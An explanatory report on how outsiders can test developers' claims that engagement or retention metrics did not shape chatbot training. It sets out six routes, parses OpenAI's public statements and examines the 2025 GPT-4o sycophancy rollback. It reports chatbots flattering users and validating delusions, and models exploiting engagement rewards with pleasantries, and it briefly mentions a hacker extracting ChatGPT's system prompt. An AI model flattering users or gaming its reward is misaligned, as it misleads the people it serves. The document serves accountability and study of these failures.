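# How outsiders can test a developer's claim that commercial metrics did not shape AI training

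## How a commercial metric can reach a model's training

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. The companies behind these products earn money from subscriptions, advertising or business customers, so they count how many people use the product, how often and for how long. Some of them say these counts play no part in how they train the model. To test that claim, an outsider needs to know how training works and where a commercial metric could influence it. A metric can enter at more points than the phrase "trained for engagement" suggests, and at some of them it leaves no number in the training data.

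### From raw text to a released model

Training starts when a network learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model mostly just continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models complete an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at this early stage, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with scraps of unrelated web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has had later training, gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. All the training that produces this second kind of behaviour is called post-training.

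Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to reproduce good answers to sample questions, written by people or other models. The developer then collects preference data by showing a labeller two answers to the same question and recording which one the labeller prefers. Many such records are used to train a reward model, a network that reads a question and an answer and returns a single score. The usual fitting rule, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. During reinforcement learning, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model's weights (the numbers inside it) to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty on drift keeps the language model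 close to where it started, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers similar to those in its training data.

The score need not come from human labellers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes AI judges and automatic checkers, such as unit tests for code, as two other common sources, and notes that all three produce a score that training pushes upward. Any such score is a reward signal, whatever it measures. It is always a simplified stand-in for what the developer wants, and training tends to raise it in the easiest way, which may be through longer or more flattering answers.

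During training, a developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and often trains several variants with different data or settings. The developer compares these candidates on benchmarks, with human graders, and sometimes in an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions and compares what they do. The developer then releases one candidate to the public and uses questions and votes from its conversations in the next round. Lambert calls this part of training the interface between model and product, because a company can try a new feature there faster and more cheaply than in the earlier stage. For the same reason, a commercial metric is most likely to enter training here.

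### The numbers a business watches

A commercial metric here means any number that a company wants to raise for business reasons. Revenue from subscriptions and advertising is the obvious example. Measures of use also count, such as time spent and the number of daily, weekly and monthly active users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper on Pinterest's recommendations, lists all three active-user counts among its measures of success.

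Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time, which varies by company. Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. Its paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) measures the fraction of users who are active on a given day after their first conversation, preferably the thirtieth. Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts users as retained if they are still active between days 8 and 14. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another Meta team, reports "engagement breadth", roughly how regularly the average user engages at all during a test week, and "engagement depth", the average amount of engagement among those who do.

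Most of these metrics take a long time to measure. A company has to wait thirty days to learn its thirty-day retention, and it cannot easily trace a user's return to one particular answer. So it looks for a faster signal that correlates with the metric. Han and colleagues did this openly. They compared several reactions that Meta AI users could leave on a message and found that a rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day share of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% for thumbs up. These are only correlations, since a cheerful user may both send hearts and come back, but they were part of the reason the team chose the heart as its training signal. A heart or a thumbs up is not itself a commercial metric, but when a company chooses it because it predicts retention, retention begins to influence training. The developer could still make the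 literally true claim that it had never trained on retention.

### Six routes

A commercial metric can reach a model's training in six ways:

1. The developer computes part of the reward signal from the metric, or from a prediction of it.
2. The developer uses votes, ratings or reactions from users as preference data.
3. The developer chooses among checkpoints by an A/B test on the metric.
4. The developer picks training prompts, grading rubrics or labeller instructions for commercial ends.
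5. The developer writes commercial aims into the model specification, its statement of how the model should behave, and trains towards that document.
6. The developer trains on the outputs of an earlier model that the metric had shaped.

The published examples come from companies that were willing to describe what they did. They are good evidence that a commercial metric can reach a model's training and of how this happens in practice, but they don't help establish whether a company that denies doing this has done it.

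The Chai Research paper is the early open example of a reward computed from engagement (route 1). Its chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies dull. The team labeled a reply as engaging if the conversation continued after it, and as not engaging if the user pressed the button to regenerate it. A reward model trained on these labels then scored four candidate replies each time, and the user saw the highest-scoring one.

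Irvine and colleagues ran a thirty-day test on new users with three versions of the reward model and a control group without one. The version that predicted that the conversation would continue made conversations 23.6% longer and raised thirty-day retention by 12.1%. The version that predicted that the user would not ask for a retry made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. The version that predicted both had the best retention, 30.3% above the control group, plus or minus 4.5 points. Retention evidently does not rise in step with conversation length, so a denial about one does not cover the other. The paper calls for some caution because Chai tested its own product, a few results have an "X" in place of a number, and the abstract claims conversations up to 70% longer while the tables in the main text reach about 51%.

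The reward model in these tests only chose among finished replies and never changed the chatbot's weights. Chai had built the engagement reward but had not yet trained the chatbot on it. The team described its work as a first step toward doing so.

Meta used predictions of user engagement to train the model behind the user-made AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues trained a separate model to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes of a reply, and used its prediction as one of the scores for choosing which answers to fine-tune the next version on. They decided against using such predictions directly in reinforcement learning because the scores were too easy to exploit. For example, users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so the score for predicted thumbs up favoured pleasantries.

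Route 2 has the same weakness, and user votes contributed to the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. Han and colleagues measured how training on a user reaction changes a model. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict that reaction, then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to the predicted heart, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. The tone became bubblier, and under strong optimisation the model began using closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Helpfulness scores dropped further as the weight rose, and safety scores slipped too, although the paper's introduction describes both as maintained.

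Votes can also shape a model without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used shortcut, trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* and proved that it amounts to fitting a reward that exists only implicitly, in the language model's own probabilities. An inspector who asked for "the reward model" would therefore get nothing, even if votes had shaped the language model.

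In route 3, the developer uses the metric to compare whole models rather than to score individual answers. Nie and colleagues put every model update through an A/B test, typically for a week with 10% of traffic in each group. Seven of the eight versions they deployed after launch raised both the breadth of engagement, by up to 8.8%, and its depth, by up to 19.4%. The test results also changed how the team trained its models. The team switched to a new reinforcement learning algorithm after it raised breadth by 1.52% in a test, and after version 12 lost 2.9% in depth, they capped how far later versions could push up the reward model's score. Even a developer that kept all user data out of its reward could steer a model toward higher engagement by repeatedly making choices like these.

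A live test is not always necessary. Across ten earlier models, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their heart predictor's average score and the change in hearts that users later gave, and they propose using the score as a check that a model must pass before release. An A/B test belongs under route 3 only if its result can affect what the company does. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) reports engagement gains for a model that writes answers in the AI search of RedNote, a Chinese social platform. Whether this example qualifies depends on what RedNote would have done had the numbers fallen. A commercial metric need not reward long sessions; the researchers took it as a good sign, for example, that people had less need to rephrase their searches.

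Route 4 is harder to detect from the data. Labellers at Meta ranked pairs of answers by how engaging they were, and Nie and colleagues name these rankings as their main reward signal. The records would show only which answer was preferred, while the commercial purpose would appear in the instructions. Prompt selection worked in a similar way. The team made sure that at least 10% of the sampled conversations were first turns, to improve first impressions, and balanced short conversations against long ones partly to retain heavy users. Where an AI model does the grading, the rubric in its prompt replaces the labeller's instructions and could include the same aims.

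OpenAI published its model specification, the Model Spec, in 2024, and Anthropic has a comparable document that it calls a constitution. Lambert reports, citing a remark by the Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell, that the company uses its constitution to guide supervised training. Any instruction in such a document can therefore influence the model's weights. In an invented example of route 5, a company might add an instruction to end each answer by proposing a next step, because doing so lengthens sessions. Lambert also notes that outsiders do not know how much effort a developer puts into making a model follow its specification, so a commercially motivated instruction shows what the developer intended but not how much it affected the model.

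Inheritance (route 6) was routine at Meta, where Nie and colleagues drew their fine-tuning answers from a pool of existing models. The pool included larger models that they had developed by the same engagement-driven process and never released to users. Training prompts can also pass on a trait, because they often include a previous model's replies from earlier in the conversation. The team once hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not favour them, but the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributed the increase to the new model imitating the style of the conversation so far. Emoji use is not a commercial metric, but a habit produced by engagement training could be passed on in the same way. Traits can also pass between different companies' models when one trains on the other's outputs.

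### What changes answers without training

Much of what a user sees comes from outside the model's weights. A company can use a system prompt, the instructions it gives the model at the time of use, to tell it to end every reply with a question. Retrieval, which fetches documents and places them before the model, can favour pages from business partners. Advertising can appear beside an answer or inside it. Chai's choice among four replies also happens outside the weights, as do techniques Lambert describes for shifting a model's internal activity while it is answering, which can change its apparent personality without retraining. A developer could use any of these to serve a commercial metric and still truthfully say that the metric had not shaped training.

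If a company fine-tunes on transcripts of such conversations, however, the responses that the system prompt or selection step produced become training material, and the case falls under route 6. In 2023, Chai described a plan of this sort, in which it would repeatedly use the latest user conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn.

### How far a small reward moves a model

For routes that work through the reward there is a standard result that shows how much influence a metric can have. Reinforcement learning of the kind described above looks for the model with the highest value of

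average reward − b × drift,

where drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values (formally the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability) and b sets the strength of the penalty. At the best compromise, nothing is left to gain by moving a little probability from one answer to another. That can hold only if r − b × log(p/p₀) is the same for every possible answer to a given question, r being an answer's reward, p₀ its starting probability and p its probability after training. Solving for p gives

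p = p₀ × exp(r/b) / Z,

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues build their method on this formula, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the method from it in the same way. The formula itself is older than today's chatbots built on large language models: *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) credits the proof to earlier work, some of it from 2007.

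Suppose a question has two possible answers that are equally helpful and, before training, equally likely. One scores 0.2 higher on predicted retention, perhaps because it ends with a teasing offer to say more. If the reward includes the retention score and b is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, so the model gives it about 88% of the time. If the reward leaves out retention, each answer stays at 50%.

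The outcome depends heavily on the settings. The figure falls to about 65% if the retention score has a weight of 0.3, and to 55% if it has full weight but the penalty is ten times as strong. If the other answer were more helpful by 0.1, the model would still give the one that scores better on retention 73% of the time. An answer that the starting model gave 1% of the time would rise to only about 7%, so a reward mostly amplifies habits the model already has. Real training also stops short of the exact optimum, so the numbers are best read as a guide to the direction and rough size of the effect.

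The formula contains only the total reward. If training had used no retention score and the favoured answer had instead scored 0.2 higher for helpfulness, the model would also have given that answer 88% of the time.

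## Working out what the developer has claimed

Training on retention and training on helpfulness can produce the same model, so an outsider needs to know exactly what a developer has denied before looking for evidence against the denial. Public statements are seldom that exact, because companies write them for customers, not auditors. For example, "We don't optimize for engagement" may be true of the reward signal even if the company uses engagement to choose which models to release. An outsider can break such a statement into narrower claims, each of which could be disproved with evidence that is possible to obtain.

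### What to pin down

Start with the metric. "Engagement" can mean minutes, messages, visits or votes. Even "time spent" is ambiguous, since the total time that people spend in an app on a given day is

number of users × share who open it that day × minutes per visitor.

A developer that denies that "time spent" shaped training has to specify whether it means total time or time per visitor, because the total can rise while time per visitor stays the same. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, and 30% of them open it on a given day for 20 minutes each, for a total of 6,000 minutes. If a new model raises that share to 33% and visits last as long as before, the total rises 10% to 6,600 minutes. A company that aimed only at daily returns would then have raised total time spent, but could still report no change in minutes per visitor.

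The developer also needs to specify which route the claim covers, out of the six by which a metric can enter training. A developer could keep commercial metrics out of the reward signal and still use them to choose among checkpoints.

The next step is to establish which models and dates the claim covers. Most denials are in the present tense, so they cover only what the company was doing when it made them. The documents behind a claim change too. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared two versions of OpenAI's specification and found that OpenAI had restructured it around five values and moved a rule on side effects to a level where users can override it. Anyone testing whether a model "follows the Model Spec" has to name the version.

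A developer can use a commercial metric directly, by putting the number or a prediction of it into the reward or the release decision, or indirectly, by training on another signal because it correlates with the metric. Meta's researchers used retention indirectly when they chose heart reactions partly for their link with it. Indirect use is much harder to prove because an outsider has to show both that the developer chose the signal and why.

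Finally, a claim may be about intention, procedure or effect. "We did not set out to hold your attention" is about intention, and plans and targets are the evidence for or against it. "We did not use session length in training" is about procedure, which can be settled from records. "It made no difference to the answers" is about effect, which can be tested only by comparing models or answers. One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. A company could use return rates to choose a release without wanting to keep anyone talking, and the release might be the same as the one it would have chosen anyway.

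### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI published two relevant statements less than six months apart. The earlier one, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025), contains little about training despite its title. OpenAI wrote that its goal was not to hold people's attention, which is a statement of intention. It added, "Instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks, we care more" about whether people leave having done what they came for. "Instead of" suggests that OpenAI ignores time and clicks, while "care more" suggests that it counts them but gives them less weight. An outsider can hold the company only to the second, weaker claim.

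In the next sentence OpenAI acknowledged that it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it took their visits as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It added that people whom ChatGPT really helps will decide to subscribe. OpenAI therefore played down two commercial metrics, accepted return visits as a sign of usefulness, and treated subscriptions as a welcome result. It did not say whether return rates played any part in training. It did write that it had changed how it used feedback after an update earlier that year and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. Since OpenAI takes return visits as a sign of usefulness, it might well use them to measure long-term usefulness too, but it did not say that it does.

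The later statement appears in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 16, 2026). In it, Fidji Simo, who leads the company's product work, set out five principles, two of which concern this subject. Under "answer independence" she wrote, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Under "long-term value" she wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

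The sentence about ads is a claim about effect, and it has two possible meanings. The narrow one is that the ad shown under an answer does not change that answer, and the wide one is that the advertising business has not changed how ChatGPT answers anyone. Commercial influence of the wide kind might never look like an ad. *Advertising Will Change AI*, a post by dfewer on the site of a Canadian legal clinic, says it could take the form of ranking, framing, omission, defaults or nudges. The post also notes that OpenAI has not explained how it audits answer independence or what independent verification would look like. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports the objection that users cannot check for subtle favouritism without access to training data or fine-tuning. That is right about the wide meaning, but an outsider can test the narrow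 one by asking the same questions with and without ads.

In January, OpenAI was not yet showing ads, so "ads do not influence the answers" described a plan. It became a statement about a working product on February 9, when OpenAI began testing ads with adults on the free and cheapest paid tiers in the United States. dfewer complains that the principles are in the present tense and commit OpenAI to nothing in the future. This is wrong about answer independence, because *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026) ("Testing ads in ChatGPT"), OpenAI's announcement of the test, lists independent and unbiased answers among the things that "will always remain true". It makes no such promise about time spent.

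"We do not optimize for time spent" goes further than the August wording, since "optimize" naturally covers training. But it leaves out clicks, which the August wording listed alongside time spent. By February OpenAI had a new use for clicks, because it reports total views and clicks to advertisers. The omission may mean nothing, but nobody can assume that the August sentence about clicks still applied in 2026. The denial also omits return rates, daily active users and subscriptions. In a mocking paraphrase of the principle, dfewer has the company optimising first for retention, then for conversion to paid plans, then for revenue per user.

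The bland-sounding sentence "Answers are optimized based on what's most helpful to you" may matter most. If return visits show usefulness, as OpenAI argued in August, then a reward for return visits could count as a reward for helpfulness, and the sentence would still hold even if outsiders discovered a retention reward. The outsider therefore has to ask OpenAI at the start whether "helpful" covers return visits. The outsider can assess OpenAI's argument at the end of the inquiry, when wording a finding.

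The table below restates the two posts as statements that could be proved false. Statement 1 applies from August 4, 2025. Statements 2 to 7 apply to the models in ChatGPT from January 16, 2026, though nobody could test statement 5 before February 9. OpenAI did not make statement 8 in either post, but readers can easily assume it did.

| No. | Testable statement | Type of claim and route | What would refute it |
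|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI gives time spent and clicks less weight than finished tasks when it judges ChatGPT's success. | Procedure; no route named | A target or launch decision in which minutes or clicks outweighed finished tasks |
| 2 | No reward signal came from time spent or from a prediction of it. | Procedure, direct; route 1 (reward) | A reward formula, or labels for a reward model, that include session length |
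| 3 | OpenAI did not choose among checkpoints by time spent. | Procedure, direct; route 3 (release choice) | A launch review that counts longer use in a candidate's favour |
| 4 | OpenAI did not adopt any training signal because it predicts time spent. | Intention and procedure, indirect; routes 1, 2 and 4 (reward, votes, rubrics) | An analysis that ties a vote or rating to time spent, and a decision to train on it for that reason |
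| 5 | The ad shown in a conversation does not change the answer. | Effect at the time of use; no training route | Answers to the same questions that differ systematically with ads on and off |
| 6 | Advertisers' interests did not shape the model's weights. | Effect, direct or indirect; any route | A rubric, prompt set or specification clause that favours advertisers, and a measurable change in the model trained with it |
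| 7 | OpenAI optimises answers only for helpfulness to the user. | Procedure; routes 1 to 3 (reward, votes, release choice) | A reward component or release criterion with some other purpose |
| 8 | Return rates, daily active users and subscriptions played no part in training. | Not claimed | Evidence of their use would contradict neither post, unless OpenAI accepts that it breaks statement 7 |

OpenAI might object that it meant only statement 2, not statements 3 and 4. That objection would be fair and useful. Before testing anything, an outsider should send the company a list like this and ask which statements it accepts, because a developer that has agreed to a precise statement cannot later fall back on a vaguer one.

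### Statements by other companies

Read the same way, some statements by other developers rule out little. In September 2026 the American outlet 404 Media reported on contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. According to *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, an account of that report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human ratings to improve Claude, where users have allowed it to use their data. Google tells users that people may review some saved conversations with Gemini, its chatbot, to improve its AI services. Both are statements about procedure that identify a source of data but mention no metric. A discovery about retention therefore could not contradict them, and they do not support a claim that either company ignores retention.

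The answer in such cases depends on the instructions that raters receive (route 4). OpenAI's contractors score answers from 1 to 7, and Báo Gia Lai reports that their guidelines tell them to mark down mechanical prose, unsuitable emojis, excessive flattery and answers in which ChatGPT poses as a person with feelings. One might expect an engagement-driven rubric to tolerate or reward these habits. The guidelines are therefore modest evidence in OpenAI's favour, but only for this source of ratings and the period in which they applied.

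Meta's researchers and the companion-chatbot company Chai Research have published admissions, which need to be read as strictly as denials. Chai's 2023 paper is evidence of how the company picked replies, but not of how it trained the chatbot's weights. Meta's paper on user-made characters covers only those characters, over a stated series of versions, so it doesn't prove how Meta trains its general assistant, Meta AI. The experiment with heart reactions did involve Meta AI, but it establishes only what a test group received, not what every user has now.

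### The GPT-4o case: what users found

OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, is the best-documented case in which outsiders can compare a developer's statements with what later became public. The facts came first from users, then from the company, and, after a long gap, from people inside it.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users objected almost at once that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering. One asked it, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that ChatGPT called her own outlines "a game-changer". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that the behaviour clearly went against the company's own specification. Fortune reported that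 week that the version then in force contained the sentence "The assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them".

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its system prompt, which he compared with the prompt in use after the company withdrew the update. By his account, which Goldman relays, the earlier prompt told ChatGPT to match the user's "vibe" and tone, and the later one told it to be direct and avoid ungrounded flattery. This complicates any inference about training, because some of the flattery may have come from the prompt rather than the weights. OpenAI changed the prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and started restoring the previous model on Monday, so the new prompt ran on the updated model for a few hours. Someone who had been asking it the same questions every hour could have estimated how much of the problem the prompt alone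 removed, but by Tuesday both the prompt and the model had changed.

Users therefore established within days that the model flattered people and that this broke the specification. They could not establish why it did so, because flattery has many possible causes. For the same reason, the flattery neither proves nor disproves any of the eight statements in the table.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and promised changes to the company's training techniques and system prompts. The full explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on May 2, a week after the release was complete. It remains the most informative document in the case.

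OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including an additional reward signal built from users' thumbs up and thumbs down (route 2). Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights or an experiment without the thumbs signal.

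The other is the release decision (route 3). Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and "usage patterns". In this case the results were good. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery that could have supported their view. OpenAI launched the model "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and conceded that this had been the wrong call.

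Within a week, the company itself had disclosed that user votes had entered the reward and that a live test which included some measure of usage had decided a release. The public still did not know which measure. "Usage patterns" might mean minutes, messages or return visits, and statement 3, about choosing checkpoints by time spent, depends on which of these the company used.

OpenAI also described the harmful behaviour as unintended. There is no reason to doubt this, but outsiders do not need to prove intent to show that a commercial metric helped to select a flattering model.

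### What insiders added after seven months

The New York Times supplied the missing name in November, after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. The Star's syndicated copy, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), is dated November 25, seven months after OpenAI completed the release on April 25.

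Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how the company chose the update. Engineers made many candidates with slightly different recipes, and the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety went into A/B tests. One version, later known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH, and one member said it had felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. The reporters' summary is that "performance metrics won out over vibes."

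Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in an interview that in early 2023 OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT by the hour, day, week and month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which users returned daily and weekly had become an important measure by April 2025.

In May, OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some of them were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, and the reporters' order of events places this before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. The date of the channel's first message and the notes of the launch meeting would show which account is more accurate.

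The release of HH does not establish that return rates influenced OpenAI's choice, because users both preferred its answers and returned more often. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have released it with good preference scores and flat return rates. To show that the return rate mattered, they would need the criteria used in the launch review or evidence that a rival candidate lost because its return rate was lower. OpenAI later rolled HH back to an update from late March, known internally as GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which would include GG. The rollback thus replaced one flattering version with another, so comparing the two understates how far either had moved from an ordinary model.

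### Votes, daily users and the December memo

Two weeks later, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) described in the Wall Street Journal how GPT-4o had learned from users' votes. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* reports that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make the model sycophantic and had also raised engagement, as measured on internal dashboards of daily active users. One person who had worked on the model said the gain was "like a 'wow' bump".

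The Journal article describes the method further down. Low (2025) reposted the article on his blog in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, and *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, quotes the same passage. ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices in training. People involved called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote between two models' answers. Engineers kept relying on ChatGPT users' choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that overuse could make the model unsafe.

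OpenAI's May account described the vote-based signal as an addition in the April update, and side-by-side preferences as something the company looked at in A/B tests. According to the Journal's sources, however, side-by-side choices had been shaping GPT-4o since before its release in May 2024. If so, this use of votes took about 19 months to become public, through people the Journal does not name. The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are different data from side-by-side choices. But a reader who took OpenAI's account as complete would have dated the influence of user votes a year too late. The Journal published a further report in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, it said that researchers collected millions of head-to-head choices and trained updates to GPT-4o on them, which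 agrees with the earlier report.

By then, parts of two internal documents had also become public. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo of goals, one of which was to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This is strong evidence of what OpenAI wanted for the product. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) similarly describes a company target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, which ChatGPT missed. Neither target shows how OpenAI trained its models, since a company can gain users through price, marketing or a faster app.

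The second document bears more directly on training. On Monday, December 1, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo's existence the next day from its own sources. About a week later, the Journal quoted its instruction to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which gave reaching the top of LM Arena as an example of the aim. Schechner and colleagues interpret this as a call to use more one-click feedback in training. That reading is plausible given the history, but the quoted words mention neither training nor retention. LM Arena measures which answer people like, not whether they come back.

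### What OpenAI replied, and which statements are affected

OpenAI did not dispute its interest in return visits. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times, in almost the same words as the August post, that the company watches return visits as a sign of usefulness. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, and so can make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. The company also told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep feedback signals from becoming too powerful. This is a claim about procedure, and it in effect confirms that feedback signals were still in use. OpenAI did not deny in any of these replies that return rates were among the results when it chose HH.

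The case damages OpenAI's published statements less than its reputation might suggest. Statements 2, 3 and 4 in the table are all about time spent, and no source in the case reports that OpenAI used minutes or session length as a reward, a release criterion, or a reason for choosing a signal. The insiders spoke of daily returns and daily active users, which bear on statement 8, a statement OpenAI never made. The evidence on that statement is substantial, because several employees describe a release for which return rates were among the favourable results, and the company's own account partly supports them. The case does not contradict statement 1, since OpenAI said in August that it watched returns.

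Statement 7, that OpenAI optimises answers only for helpfulness, is more doubtful. In August, OpenAI distinguished between real usefulness and "whether you liked the answer in the moment", and votes measure the second. HH came nine months before the January principles, so it cannot refute a claim about the models of January 2026. Altman's memo came only about six weeks before the principles. If OpenAI relied more heavily on votes to train the models that followed, statement 7 would be false by OpenAI's own distinction. So far, though, only an instruction to staff has become public, and outsiders would need a training record to tell whether staff carried it out.

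On advertising, statements 5 and 6, the case is silent. OpenAI began testing ads on February 9, 2026, and retired GPT-4o four days later.

Secondhand accounts have often been less careful than the insiders. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the Times had reported that OpenAI optimised the chatbot "specifically to boost interaction rates". That wording presents a decision to release an update with several favourable results as a training objective with a single purpose. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, likewise took the December memo to mean using feedback to boost engagement even if it increased sycophancy, although the words quoted from the memo don't mention that trade-off. A developer can easily rebut an outsider who repeats these versions. An outsider can defend the narrower claim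 that four unnamed employees say HH raised daily returns by users in the test, and that OpenAI says it launched the update because of positive signals from users. The launch review for HH would show whether those signals included the daily returns.

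## Which records to ask for, and who can demand them

Internal documents could confirm or refute most of the eight statements drawn from OpenAI's posts. An outsider has to name the documents precisely, because a request for "anything about engagement" lets the company decide what engagement means. The outsider also needs someone who can obtain them, in practice a regulator, a party to a lawsuit, or an auditor the company has agreed to let in.

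### The records for each route

| Route | Records to ask for | A damning entry | A clean entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward signal | The configuration of every reinforcement learning run, with each reward component, its weight and the spread of its scores; the labels behind each reward model | A component that predicts whether the user will return within seven days, with a weight above zero | A full list of components, each with a definition and with labels that owe nothing to usage |
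| 2. User votes | The list of preference data sources, and the analysis that led the team to adopt each one | A slide that recommends thumbs up because they predict retention | No user reactions among the sources, or a reason for using them that has nothing to do with usage |
| 3. Release choice | A/B test reports for all candidates, including the losers; dated launch criteria; minutes of the launch decision | A note that one candidate answers better but another will ship because more users came back | Criteria without usage metrics, or a release that won on quality despite a lower return rate |
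| 4. Prompts, rubrics and instructions | Every version of the labeller guidelines and of the prompts for AI graders; the rules for sampling training prompts | An instruction to prefer the answer that keeps the conversation going | An instruction to mark down teasers and needless questions; sampling by topic or difficulty |
| 5. Model specification | Drafts, comments and change history, including clauses the company never published | A comment that defends a clause because it lengthens sessions | A rationale about what users need, and no requests from growth or advertising staff |
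| 6. Earlier models | A list of every model whose outputs entered the training data, released or not, with the system prompts in force at the time | A source model that the company had trained with an engagement reward | A chain of models, each with clean records for the other five routes |
| Any route | Dashboards that the training team watched; staff targets; bonus rules | A bonus for post-training staff that depends on daily active users | Targets for post-training staff that depend on answer quality alone |

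A reward weight means little without the spread of the scores it multiplies. Suppose predicted retention has a weight of only 0.05 and helpfulness has a weight of 1, but two answers to the same question typically differ by 2 on retention and by 0.1 on helpfulness. Each score then contributes 0.1 to the difference in total reward. With the drift penalty of 0.1 from the earlier example, the retention score alone multiplies the odds of the answer it favours by exp(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7, so a developer who called its 5% weight negligible would be badly wrong.

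Launch minutes are most useful to an outsider when one candidate had better quality and another had higher usage. Suppose this happened in six of a developer's 20 releases. If the developer chose the candidate with better retention all six times, written criteria that mention only quality would be hard to believe, because even a coin toss would produce that result only one time in 64. If it chose the candidate with better answers every time, it would have good evidence for its denial. When one candidate leads on both measures, as HH apparently did, the outsider has to rely on the written reasons.

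Dashboards, targets and bonuses are evidence of motive. A bonus for the people who set reward weights would be much more relevant than a product-wide target such as the "Code Orange" goal, but an outsider would still need one of the records in the first six rows to show that those people acted on it.

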